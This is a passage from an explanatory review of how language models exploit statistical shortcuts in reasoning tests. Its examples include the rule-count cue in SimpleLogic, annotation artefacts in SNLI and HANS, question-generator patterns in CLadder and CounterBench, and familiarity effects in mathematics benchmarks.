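which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A model with n layers can solve any problem of depth n − 2 or less this way. The standard BERT has 12 layers, and the version with hand-set weights solved every problem up to depth 10.

### Two samplers for the same problems

Sampling uniformly from all possible problems would produce a poor training set. Large problems so outnumber small ones that over 99.99% of the sample would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two other samplers.

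Rule-priority sampling picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules at random, fills in the facts and rules at random, and picks a query. Forward chaining then gives the answer.

Label-priority sampling works in the opposite order. It arranges the adjectives in layers and labels each one true or false at random. Each adjective above the first layer gets a rule whose conditions are adjectives from the layer below with the same label. The sampler then adds random rules but discards any that would derive a false adjective from true ones. The true adjectives in the first layer become the facts.

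Either sampler could produce the problem about Alice. Rule-priority sampling would draw the two facts and three rules, then derive from them that "brave", "calm", "eager" and "friendly" are true. Label-priority sampling would start by making those four true and "angry" and "dull" false, then choose rules that fit. The samplers differ only in how likely they are to produce each problem, so training a model on problems from one and testing it on problems from the other is an out-of-distribution test in which the intended rule stays the same.

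The researchers generated 80,000 problems per depth with each sampler, or 560,000 per sampler, and set some aside for testing. They also trained BERT on a mixture of problems from the two samplers and tested it on problems from LP*, a slight variant of the label-priority sampler that tends to give each query more alternative proofs. The table gives accuracy in percent at each depth; random guessing would score 50%.

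| Training data | Test data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
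| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered label-priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The model trained on rule-priority data transfers well to shallow problems, so it may have learned something close to the intended rule for those. The model trained on label-priority data does better on rule-priority problems of depth 6 than on those of depth 2. A model that worked through the deductions would be unlikely to do better on problems that need six rounds than on those that need two, so this one was probably using something else. Training on data from both samplers removed the failure on problems from each, but not on LP*.

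### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical features, which summarize a problem and let a model predict its answer without solving it. The simplest is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but cannot undo a proof. In the problem about Alice, the extra rule "If calm, then angry" would make "dull" true, but no extra rule could make "friendly" false.

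A miniature version shows how much the count can reveal. Suppose that A is a fact, C is the query, B is the only other adjective, and every rule has one condition. There are six possible rules: A→B, A→C, B→A, B→C, C→A and C→B. C is provable if the problem contains A→C, or both A→B and B→C. Counting the possible sets of rules gives:

| Number of rules | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
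| Share of sets that prove C | 0% | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

If a sampler picks each number of rules equally often, answering "true" whenever a problem has at least three rules gives the right answer 85% of the time. In the real rule-priority data, 49.9% of problems with 38 rules are provable, compared with 92.7% of those with 80.

Zhang and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the link should exist in any data set not built adversarially. The logical principle concerns adding rules to a single problem, while a data set compares different problems, and the sampler determines how those differ. In the miniature version, a sampler could toss a coin for the answer, pick a number of rules from one to four, and then draw a random set of that size with the chosen answer. The number of rules would then not predict the answer, but other features still would. Among problems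 with three rules, the provable ones would average 1.3 rules concluding C, and the unprovable ones 0.4.

The same reasoning may explain why the link differs between the two samplers. Rule-priority sampling sets the number of rules first, and that number helps determine the answer. Label-priority sampling sets the answer first and discards extra rules that would change it. The share of provable problems rises with the number of rules under both samplers and under uniform sampling, but the curve differs for each. A model that has learned one curve will misjudge problems from another sampler.

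The number of facts also predicts the answer, for the same reason as the number of rules. A less obvious feature is what Zhang and colleagues call the branching factor:

(number of facts + total length of the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules).

The length of a rule is the number of adjectives in it, including the one in its conclusion. The problem about Alice has two facts and three rules, of lengths 3, 2 and 3, so its branching factor is (2 + 8) / (2 + 3) = 2. In rule-priority data, "true" is less likely when the branching factor is higher, because rules with many conditions rarely apply. Features can also be combined into new ones, so no list of them is complete.

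### Balancing the number of rules

To test whether BERT used the number of rules to predict the answer, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the rule-priority data in which half the problems with any given number of rules were provable. Deleting surplus problems to reach this balance would have changed how common each number of rules was. Only 339 of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules would have remained, compared with 6,822 of the 6,860 with 38 rules. They instead generated about ten times as many problems as they needed and selected from these, so that each number of rules stayed as common as before and the data set kept its size. They balanced only problems with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of the data. The table shows accuracy at depth 6.

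| Training data | Rule-priority test | Balanced rule-priority test | Label-priority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced rule-priority | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The first model lost 7.2 points on the balanced test, and the researchers say only its use of the number of rules can explain the loss. But the second model also lost 2.6 points, although its training had made the number of rules nearly useless for predicting the answer. Balancing keeps a larger share of unusual problems, such as unprovable ones with many rules, and these may be harder for other reasons. The difference between the two losses, about 4.6 points, is better evidence that the first model used the number of rules.

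Removing one feature raised performance on label-priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, but most of the gap remains unexplained. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) identified another possible cue. Researchers had matched the depths of provable and unprovable problems by tracing backwards from the query. In random problems matched this way, forward chaining from the facts usually stops early when the query is unprovable, so the number of forward rounds still helps predict the answer.

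### What it costs to balance several features

The cost of balancing by selection follows from a short calculation. Take all the problems with a particular value of a feature, such as 80 rules, and let p be the share that are provable. Among N such problems, the less common answer occurs N × min(p, 1 − p) times. A balanced set can contain at most twice that number. To end up with N balanced problems, one must therefore generate

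k = 1 / (2 min(p, 1 − p))

times as many. For 80 rules, p is 0.927 and k is 6.8, which matches the reduction from 2,322 problems to 339. To keep every value as common as before, the whole data set must grow by the largest k for any value. Zhang and colleagues estimated that balancing up to 110 rules would have taken a factor of more than 100, or about 56 million problems and 200 hours on a 40-core computer.

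They also calculated what it would take to balance several features together in one example setting. The formula reproduces their figures, apart from a small difference that rounding p can explain.

| Problems with | Share provable (p) | k from the formula | k in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 0.908 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 0.975 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
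| The same, and 58 rules | 0.991 | 55.6 | 55.6 |

These figures are minimums, because other settings may be even more lopsided. As more features are combined, p approaches 0 or 1 and k grows without limit. In the extreme case, the features describe the problem fully enough to determine its answer, and no selection can balance them. But it would be enough to remove only the features that are easier to learn than forward chaining.

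### Whether removing the features is infeasible

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all statistical features is computationally infeasible. Their calculation supports this only when problems are generated blindly and most are discarded. A designer who can construct the rare kinds of problem directly avoids that computation.

Vompa and Tammet edited rule-priority problems into near-copies with the opposite answer. To make a provable query unprovable, they removed facts or rules until the proof failed, then added others of similar complexity. To make an unprovable query provable, they added a rule that completed a proof and removed another rule with the same conclusion. The correlations between statistics and answers in the edited problems are roughly opposite to those in the originals, so they largely cancel when the two sets are combined.

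| Feature | Correlation with a "true" answer, original | Edited | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Mentions of the query's adjective | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Branching factor | 0.082 | −0.131 | −0.021 |

This weakens three features at once without generating millions of spare problems. It doesn't remove every cue, since these figures measure only linear relationships between one feature and the answer. A model that could recognise edited problems could also use the number of rules in opposite ways for the two halves. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that complex features may remain and that the editing is hard to implement.

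A simpler task gives stronger evidence of feasibility. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to find the next step on a path through a network of one-way links. This is equivalent to finding a proof when every rule has one condition. In random networks, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, so they designed a sampler that produced short and long searches equally often and made simple heuristics unhelpful. They trained one model on this data, one on ordinary random networks and one on star-shaped networks.

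The model trained on the designed data answered in a single pass, as BERT did, and was nearly perfect on all three kinds of network. The other two models did worse outside their own training distributions. An analysis of the first model's internal computations suggested that each layer extended the set of points reachable from every point, which is a genuine search method.

So careful design of the training data can make a transformer learn the intended rule, at least on this task. But the networks had at most 41 points, the goal was always reachable, and training took 883 million examples. Larger networks were harder to learn even with larger models, and training the models to write out their search did not solve this problem.

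### Models that write out their steps

BERT answered in one pass, whereas many later models write out intermediate steps. This should weaken the shortcut, because training on answers alone gives one true-or-false signal per problem, and the number of rules predicts much of that signal. Training on written steps also rewards each correct deduction, and the number of rules does little to predict which fact comes next.

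Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, compared training on answers alone with training that included written steps, using chains of five rules. Models trained on answers alone memorised up to 150,000 examples but scored close to chance on new ones. With written steps, a two-layer model needed about 4,000 examples to learn to apply the rules and solved new problems almost perfectly, although only about a fifth of training runs succeeded quickly. In an earlier version of the data, the generator had put one extra letter in every unprovable problem, and a model trained without steps appeared to succeed but was counting the distinct letters.

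Vompa and Tammet found a similar dependence when they trained models on rule-priority problems and tested them on label-priority ones. Adding the edited problems raised the accuracy of direct answers by an average of 7.1 points when the models also trained on written steps. Without written steps, the average change was −0.6 points, with a wide margin of error. Their explanation is that a model relying entirely on spurious correlations has nothing left to learn from when those correlations disappear.

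Even with every improvement in place, an eight-layer model that answered directly scored 95% on rule-priority problems of depth 6 and 62% on label-priority ones, which resembles BERT's result four years earlier. When Vompa and Tammet increased the number of layers to up to 128, answering directly became about as accurate as writing out the steps on label-priority problems up to the trained depth of six. Writing out the steps still worked better on deeper problems. In 2023, Van den Broeck had said that bigger transformers would not solve the problem, because the existing ones were already 99% accurate on their training distribution. Vompa and Tammet's result suggests that extra layers can help if the training data and method also change.

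The clearest success across samplers comes from a different logic task. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) trained models to decide whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. The models wrote out their guesses, deductions and corrections. One of the three samplers produced pairs of problems that differed in a single symbol but had opposite answers. Models trained on problems from any one sampler gave the right answer at least 99.1% of the time on all three. Every written step was correct in 86% to 99% of cases, depending on the training and test samplers, so the models were mostly following the procedure.

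This experiment can't isolate the effect of writing steps, because Pan and colleagues also kept the ratio of conditions to variables almost constant in all three samplers, which removed a cue much like the number of rules in SimpleLogic. Accuracy fell sharply when problems had more variables than those in training.

The steps a model writes out can themselves follow a pattern from the training data. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* reports that writing steps almost always improves generalisation, but its small models, trained on one narrow kind of problem, still failed when the problems' structure changed.

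The failures in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) came from models trained without written steps, and changes in structure hurt their performance more than changes in length. In an example of the imitation from *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a model had learned to apply a letter-substitution rule twice and write out both stages. When the task called for one application, it still wrote two stages of text and got the answer wrong.

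Models can also learn to write out steps through reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) links success to having enough simple examples in the training data. In one experiment, a transformer trained on problems needing at most four steps solved problems needing up to eleven.

*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy et al., 2025) tested large commercial models on new SimpleLogic-style problems with depths up to 11. OpenAI's GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering, scored 100% whether the problems used ordinary adjectives or random strings such as "a#d}". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with adjectives and about 65% with random strings. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length first, scored 64% with adjectives and 65% with random strings. The accuracy of the smaller models that the researchers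 trained on problems up to depth 7 fell from about 90% on the shallowest problems to about 50% on the deepest.

Roy and colleagues changed the depth and vocabulary but not the sampler, so they did not repeat the test that BERT failed. But they did not train GPT-5 on their problems, and it scored just as well without examples in the prompt, so it had little opportunity to learn how the number of rules predicted the answer in that data set.

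## Cues left by the people and programs that write test questions

In SimpleLogic, the number of rules predicted the answer because of how a program sampled the problems. Test questions can also contain construction artefacts, which are cues to the answer left by the people or program that wrote them. To look for these cues, researchers often train a partial-input baseline, a model that gets only part of each question, too little to solve it properly. If this model scores well above chance, something in that part predicts the answer.

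### Answering without the first sentence

Partial-input baselines became common in research on natural language inference, the task that SNLI's sentence pairs test. To build SNLI, researchers showed paid online workers a photo caption (the premise) and asked them to write three sentences (the hypotheses): one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true ("neutral") and one definitely false.

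Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the words and adjacent word pairs of the hypotheses. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test questions correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tested a hypothesis-only model on ten data sets, and it clearly beat the most common label on six.

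The cues came from the workers' habits. Gururangan and colleagues found them by calculating the pointwise mutual information of each word and label,

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))],

which is zero if the two are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Contradictions often contained "nobody", "no" or "sleeping", since a sleeping person isn't doing whatever the caption describes. They also contained "cat", probably because so many of the captions were about dogs. For sentences that followed from the caption, workers often swapped a specific word for a general one, such as "animal" or "outdoors". Both words appear in the example that the researchers gave the workers as guidance, so the instructions may have caused part of the problem. Length helped too, because about half the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral.

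Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models trained on complete pairs benefited from these cues by splitting the test questions into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap is consistent with this, but some questions may be easy for both the classifier and the full models for other reasons. A model that used only the classifier's cues would also have failed on the second group, so the full models must have learned something from the premises.

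A low score from a model that sees only part of each question isn't necessarily reassuring, because a model that sees the whole question may do no better. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports results on a data set that people wrote specifically to defeat existing models. In the data set's two harder rounds, a model that saw both sentences scored about 43%, and one that saw only the hypothesis scored about 42%.

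### Cues in how the sentences relate

A model that is given only the hypothesis can't detect a cue that depends on both the premise and the hypothesis. In SNLI, 8.8% of the hypotheses that follow from their premise use only words from that premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the three labels are equally common, answering "follows" for every hypothesis that uses only words from its premise is right about 96% of the time.

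McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS for three rules of this kind, with many examples on which the rules fail:

- Lexical overlap: the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. This rule wrongly accepts "the lawyer thanked the judge" as following from "the judge thanked the lawyer".
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. This rule wrongly accepts "the lawyer resigned" given "the judge who met the lawyer resigned".
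- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. This rule wrongly accepts "the judge resigned" given "if the judge resigned, the lawyer was pleased".

BERT, one of the best models at the time, did very poorly on HANS after training on MultiNLI. This is better evidence that a model used the cue than the hypothesis-only studies provide, because the cue does not predict the right answer on HANS.

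In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) found 3,496 features that correlated significantly with a label in SNLI, and high word overlap was the strongest. They found only 43 in a set of common-sense questions, but SNLI has 72 times as many training examples, which makes weak correlations much easier to detect.

### Predicting answers from words and word pairs

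These early studies examined models trained on the data set being studied. Large language models usually answer test questions without such training, so a cue in the test can affect their answers only if they learned it elsewhere. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (2024), Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues looked for cues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and then checked whether language models seemed to follow them.

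For each benchmark, they trained logistic regression classifiers on words, adjacent word pairs and measures such as readability. They scored the classifiers with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. On a balanced yes-or-no test, 80% accuracy gives a kappa of 0.6. The best classifier exceeded 0.2, a common threshold for small but detectable agreement, on nine of the 19 benchmarks. On a test of spatial reasoning and a legal test about corporate lobbying, kappa was consistently above 0.6.

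Pacchiardi and colleagues then compared how accurately 44 language models from 11 developers answered the questions that the classifiers had got right and those they had got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did better on the questions the classifiers had got right, but the p-values were between 0.06 and 0.09 after correction for multiple comparisons, above the customary 0.05. Most of the other developers had only two models in the comparison, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Pacchiardi and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions the classifiers got right may just be easier, and that settling the matter would require experiments that change the cues.

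CLadder, a test of causal reasoning, was among the least predictable benchmarks. But a classifier that counts words can't compare two numbers, and CLadder's clearest pattern is in its numbers.

### How CLadder's questions work

CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect and calculates the answers from a formal theory. It chooses a question type, a causal graph (a diagram of which variables directly affect which), some probabilities and a story, then fills in a text template. Since the program can generate new questions for each evaluation, memorising published ones shouldn't help.

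Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, reproduce a typical question. A husband's choice to set an alarm affects both his wife's choice and whether the alarm rings, and the wife's choice also affects the alarm. The question gives these chances that the alarm rings:

| | Wife doesn't set it | Wife sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Husband doesn't set it | 8% | 54% |
| Husband sets it | 41% | 86% |

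The wife sets the alarm 74% of the time when the husband doesn't and 24% of the time when he does. Leaving aside his influence on her, does the husband make the alarm more likely to ring? The standard method keeps the wife's behaviour as it is when he doesn't set the alarm, and averages his effect over her two choices:

0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) = 0.32.

The result is positive, so the answer is "yes".

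Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that many CLadder questions have much easier solutions. They generated 9,866 new questions of ten types, including 1,200 that ask about the average effect of an action. Many of these 1,200 give the probability of an outcome without the action and then with it, and ask whether the action makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" almost always gives the right answer. A similar comparison works for another 1,200 questions, which ask about the effect of an action on those who took it.

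This is less damning than it sounds, because comparing the two probabilities is correct when no other variable influences both the action and the outcome. When there is such a variable, called a confounder, the comparison can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and doctors give a medicine to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

| | Recover with medicine | Recover without it |
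|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 50% | 40% |
| Mild cases | 90% | 80% |
| All patients | 54% | 76% |

The medicine helps both groups, but treated patients recover less often overall because most of them were severely ill. The intended rule is to check the graph for confounders and then either compare the two numbers or correct for the confounder. The shortcut is to compare the first two numbers every time. Some CLadder questions give as many as seven probabilities, and the first two still predict the answer. Comparing them almost always gives the right answer, which means that CLadder has few questions like the one about the medicine. A high score on these types could therefore come from either the shortcut or the intended rule.

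Clarke and colleagues also found patterns in the program's code. In the standard "easy" setting, effects run in consistent directions across the 37 stories that use ordinary words, so a model that recognises the story can often give the answer without using the numbers. In questions about collider bias, two variables influence a third and may appear correlated among cases selected by that third variable, though neither affects the other. The correct answer therefore depends only on whether the question asks if one "affects" or "does not affect" the other. These answers follow from sound causal reasoning, but a model could learn the pattern without understanding the reasoning.

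### What a simple model can learn from the questions

To measure how well such patterns predict answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of simple tests on features of the input. The features included the length of the question, the presence of phrases such as "more likely", and the first, second and last probabilities. The forest correctly answered 87% of the questions left out of its training, about as well as some of the leading language models do without extended reasoning.

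However, the first forest's features also included comparisons and products of the probabilities, which are not superficial because they are steps in the proper calculations. A second forest, which got the raw probabilities and BERT's numerical summary of the text, scored 76%.

Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned four open language models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, that had probably not been trained on CLadder. The models scored between 52% and 64% at first. After training on 2,000 published questions with their answers, all four scored above 80% on the new questions, and after training on 16,000, they scored above 94%. The small models improved about as fast as the large ones, which Clarke and colleagues take as a sign that all four were learning surface patterns. The experiment at least shows that enough exposure to published CLadder questions could produce scores like those of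 the leading models.

### Whether the leading models learned these patterns

The evidence that leading models were exposed to CLadder is circumstantial. CLadder has been public since 2023, many people have copied it, and newer models do better on it, though they also do better on most reasoning tests. The most direct sign that Clarke and colleagues mention is that another group saw OpenAI's o4-mini produce CLadder-style text without being asked.

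OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on the newly generated questions and between 94.1% and 95.2% on four published sets, so it doesn't seem to have benefited from memorising published questions. It could still have learned patterns in the program's questions, which the new ones share. The scores by question type are one way to check this.

| Model | All questions | Average effect | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactual |
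|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 91.7 | 99.6 | 58.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 81.4 | 96.2 | 56.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7 | 99.6 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5 | 99.1 | 69.7 | 93.4 |

The collider-bias questions contain the most reliable pattern in CLadder, and the forest learned it perfectly. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns from its training data should do well on these questions, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol did badly even with reasoning switched on. On deterministic counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened under fixed rules, the forest did no better than guessing, so its features can't explain why GPT-5.5 scored 94.0% on them.

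Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points. The model's exposure to CLadder was presumably the same with and without reasoning, so exposure alone can't explain this gain. Clarke and colleagues call learned surface patterns the most likely explanation for the leading models' performance. The table supports the weaker conclusion that such patterns could account for much of the score on some question types but not on others.

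### Deleting information the solver should need

Clarke and colleagues also removed the causal graph, the opening statement of background conditions, or both from the questions. This lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, although formal causal reasoning requires the removed information.

But the rest of a question often reveals the graph. In the alarm question, the numbers give the chance of ringing for every combination of the husband's and wife's choices, and the wife's behaviour for each choice by the husband. The final sentence also refers to the husband's effect "through wife". A good reader could reconstruct the graph from these details, so one would expect a small drop both from a model that infers the missing graph and from one that never used it.

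Next they removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% that Clarke and colleagues expected from a model reasoning properly. That expectation is too low when only one probability is missing. Without the 8% in the alarm question, the first bracket could be as low as 0.41 − 1 = −0.59, but the total would still be at least 0.08, so the answer would be "yes". A solver can also make an informed guess when a question compares two probabilities and only one remains. If that one is 80%, the missing one is probably lower. If both numbers were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, guessing this way would be right 75% of the time.

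Deleting all the numbers is a better test because it rules out these methods. If models still answer correctly, that suggests they used something in the story or the wording, which could be a pattern specific to CLadder or general knowledge about what usually causes what. Collider-bias questions are an exception, because the remaining graph is enough to answer them legitimately.

In another experiment, the researchers removed one word or word fragment at a time and asked GPT-5.2 each altered question 100 times. The model always answered one question correctly, but was almost always wrong after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different variables, it was right only 8% of the time even with no words removed. A model that carried out the calculation reliably would not behave this way. But nothing suggests that "hard" is a cue to the answer in CLadder,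 so the result is better evidence of unstable reasoning than of a particular shortcut.

### The puzzling scores on CounterBench

Finally, Clarke and colleagues argue that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,200 yes-or-no questions. These questions use invented names so that general knowledge can't help. A question in the same style would be: "Blik causes Trune, not Trune causes Vork, and Vork causes Lumbo. Would Lumbo occur if not Blik instead of Blik?" The answer is "yes", because without Blik, Trune doesn't occur, so Vork occurs and causes Lumbo.

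Clarke and colleagues asked seven OpenAI models for one-word answers. All seven, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79.1%.

These figures probably do not measure causal reasoning. Chen and colleagues got 52.8% from the much older GPT-4o with a plain prompt, but 75.8% when the prompt told it to work through the causal graph, and 89.4% with a more detailed procedure and worked examples. GPT-5.5 with reasoning also scored 94.0% on a similar task, CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals. Its 50.3% on CounterBench therefore probably has more to do with the prompt, the format or how it interpreted the questions than with an inability to solve them.

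One possible cause is that a model gives the same answer every time. Chen and colleagues found that several models did this for every question in a category, which scores exactly 50% because the answers are balanced. Another possible cause is that the questions depend on unstated conventions, such as whether an event can occur without any of its listed causes. Two doctoral students scored 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions, which suggests that the labels are mostly right. But the students had first studied guidelines and practice examples, whereas the models in Clarke and colleagues' test had only a short prompt.

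The forest had done no better than chance on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, but its score on CounterBench suggests that this data set has construction artefacts of its own. CounterBench's questions contain few numbers, so the forest must have relied mostly on their length and on particular words. The word "or" is a plausible cue for "yes". If each event needs all of its causes, removing the first cause stops everything that depends on it, and the answer is "no". A "yes" usually requires a negation or an alternative cause somewhere in the chain.

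Some of what the models learned from CLadder did carry over to CounterBench. The four open models scored about 50% on CounterBench at first, and between 59% and 72% after training on 4,000 CLadder questions. They had learned either some of the skill or a cue that both tests share.

### Showing that a model uses a cue

The dispute over CLadder illustrates a general objection to partial-input baselines, that finding a cue doesn't prove any model relies on it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare a model trained on data with such cues to a student whose practice questions make cheating possible. The student would have to cheat if half of each question were missing, but might still learn the subject from complete questions.

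They tested this with 300 SNLI pairs that a simple model had classified correctly. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis alone. For example, one hypothesis says that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, and the new premise put her in the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and be wrong.

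RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, averaged 73% on the edited pairs after ordinary training on SNLI, while a simple classifier that used only words and short phrases scored 16%. RoBERTa was clearly using the premises, but the "don't" in the title is too strong. The model had scored 91% on the ordinary test, and it scored only 42% on pairs where the edit changed the answer from "neutral" to "follows". Harder questions may explain some of this drop, but some probably reflects the old cues. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and data sets and concluded that models rely on partial input in some of them.

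Conversely, a low partial-input score doesn't rule out other cues. Srikanth and Rudinger cite a 2019 paper by Feng and colleagues for this point, and HANS and the word-pair study of CLadder both confirm it.

A comparable experiment for CLadder would keep the wording and the first two probabilities of a question but add a confounder that reverses the answer, as in the medicine example. A model that only compares the first two numbers would give the same answer as before. In a related test, Xu and colleagues changed one of the probabilities in CLadder questions by adding a sentence, and the accuracy of the best GPT, Llama and Phi models fell by about 20%. The drop doesn't show that the models used a shortcut, because the extra sentence also makes the questions harder.

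Finding out whether the leading models saw CLadder questions in training requires a separate experiment. Researchers could train two copies of an open model, one with CLadder questions in its training text and one without, and see which copy's errors more closely resemble those of the leading models. If the leading models had learned CLadder's patterns, they should err mainly on questions where those patterns give the wrong answer.

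### Private generators and simple baselines

Clarke and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to evaluate powerful models with a question-generating program once examples of its output are public. New questions prevent a model from reciting answers, but not from learning patterns in the program's output. A program could in theory avoid this problem if all its patterns also held in the real world, but the researchers think this is unlikely unless the data come from real systems.

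One suggestion is to keep the program that writes the questions, and the questions themselves, private, as organisers of a competition in causal inference have done with some success. No model could then learn the program's patterns from published examples. But a private test might still share patterns with public ones, as CounterBench may with CLadder, and outside researchers could not check it for artefacts.

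If that isn't practical, Clarke and colleagues recommend always comparing language models with a simpler model trained on the public data. This takes little effort, and it keeps people from treating a score as impressive when a random forest could match it. The comparison is more informative for each question type than for the test as a whole. On all of CLadder, GPT-5.5 with reasoning beats the forest by only 8 points, but on the deterministic counterfactuals it leads by 45.

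## How familiar facts and puzzles affect reasoning

A question can be free of construction artefacts and still be easier for a model that met its names, numbers or story in training. Better performance for this reason is a familiarity effect. A random forest trained on the test wouldn't reveal it, because the advantage comes from what the model has read elsewhere. At least three mechanisms could produce one:

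- Recall: the model remembers the answer and gives it without working through the question.
- Easier reasoning: the model works through the question but makes fewer mistakes when the material is familiar.
- Misapplied strategy: the model recognises the type of question and uses the method that usually suits that type, even when this question needs a different one.

Recall and misapplied strategies are shortcuts. Easier reasoning is not, because the model follows the intended rule, only less reliably on unfamiliar material.

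Changing a question can help distinguish between recall, greater accuracy on familiar material, and a habitual method. Suppose a passage says that Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969 and Apollo 17 in 1972, and the question asks how many years passed between the landings. The answer is 3. If the years are changed to 1954 and 1961, the answer becomes 7, but a model that relies on recall will still answer 3. A model that is merely more accurate on familiar material will make more mistakes, but its wrong answers are not especially likely to be 3. A model that subtracts the years by habit will answer both versions correctly, and will go wrong only if the question changes so that subtraction no longer works.

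| Change to the question | Recall | Easier reasoning | Misapplied strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names, same method and answer | Lower accuracy if the old names triggered the memory | Lower accuracy | No effect |
| New numbers, same method, new answer | The old answer | Lower accuracy, with varied mistakes | No effect |
| Almost the same wording, different method | The old answer | Little effect | Mistakes typical of the old method |

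### Changing names and numbers in mathematics problems

Some of the early evidence came from arithmetic. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-style models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They measured how often the terms in each problem, such as its numbers, occurred in the Pile. The models were consistently more accurate on problems with common terms. In some cases, accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of terms than for the rarest tenth. The models may have recalled more answers for common numbers, which appear in more worked sums, or found it easier to reason with numbers they had seen in many other contexts. Rare numbers also tend to be larger, so harder arithmetic could explain part of the gap.

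Another approach is to keep a familiar task but change its rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) does this, for example by asking for sums in base 9, where 35 + 27 is 63 because 5 and 7 make one nine with three left over. A model that adds in base 10 as usual will answer 62. Models generally did worse on the altered tasks, but this doesn't prove that they were reciting, because base 9 is also harder for most people who understand it.

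In 2024, researchers applied similar ideas to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI had published in 2021. Because the problems are public, models could have seen them in training and scored higher as a result. One response was GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models did noticeably worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the strongest models scored about the same on both. But because GSM1k's problems are entirely new, researchers can't use them to tell which part of the old ones was familiar.

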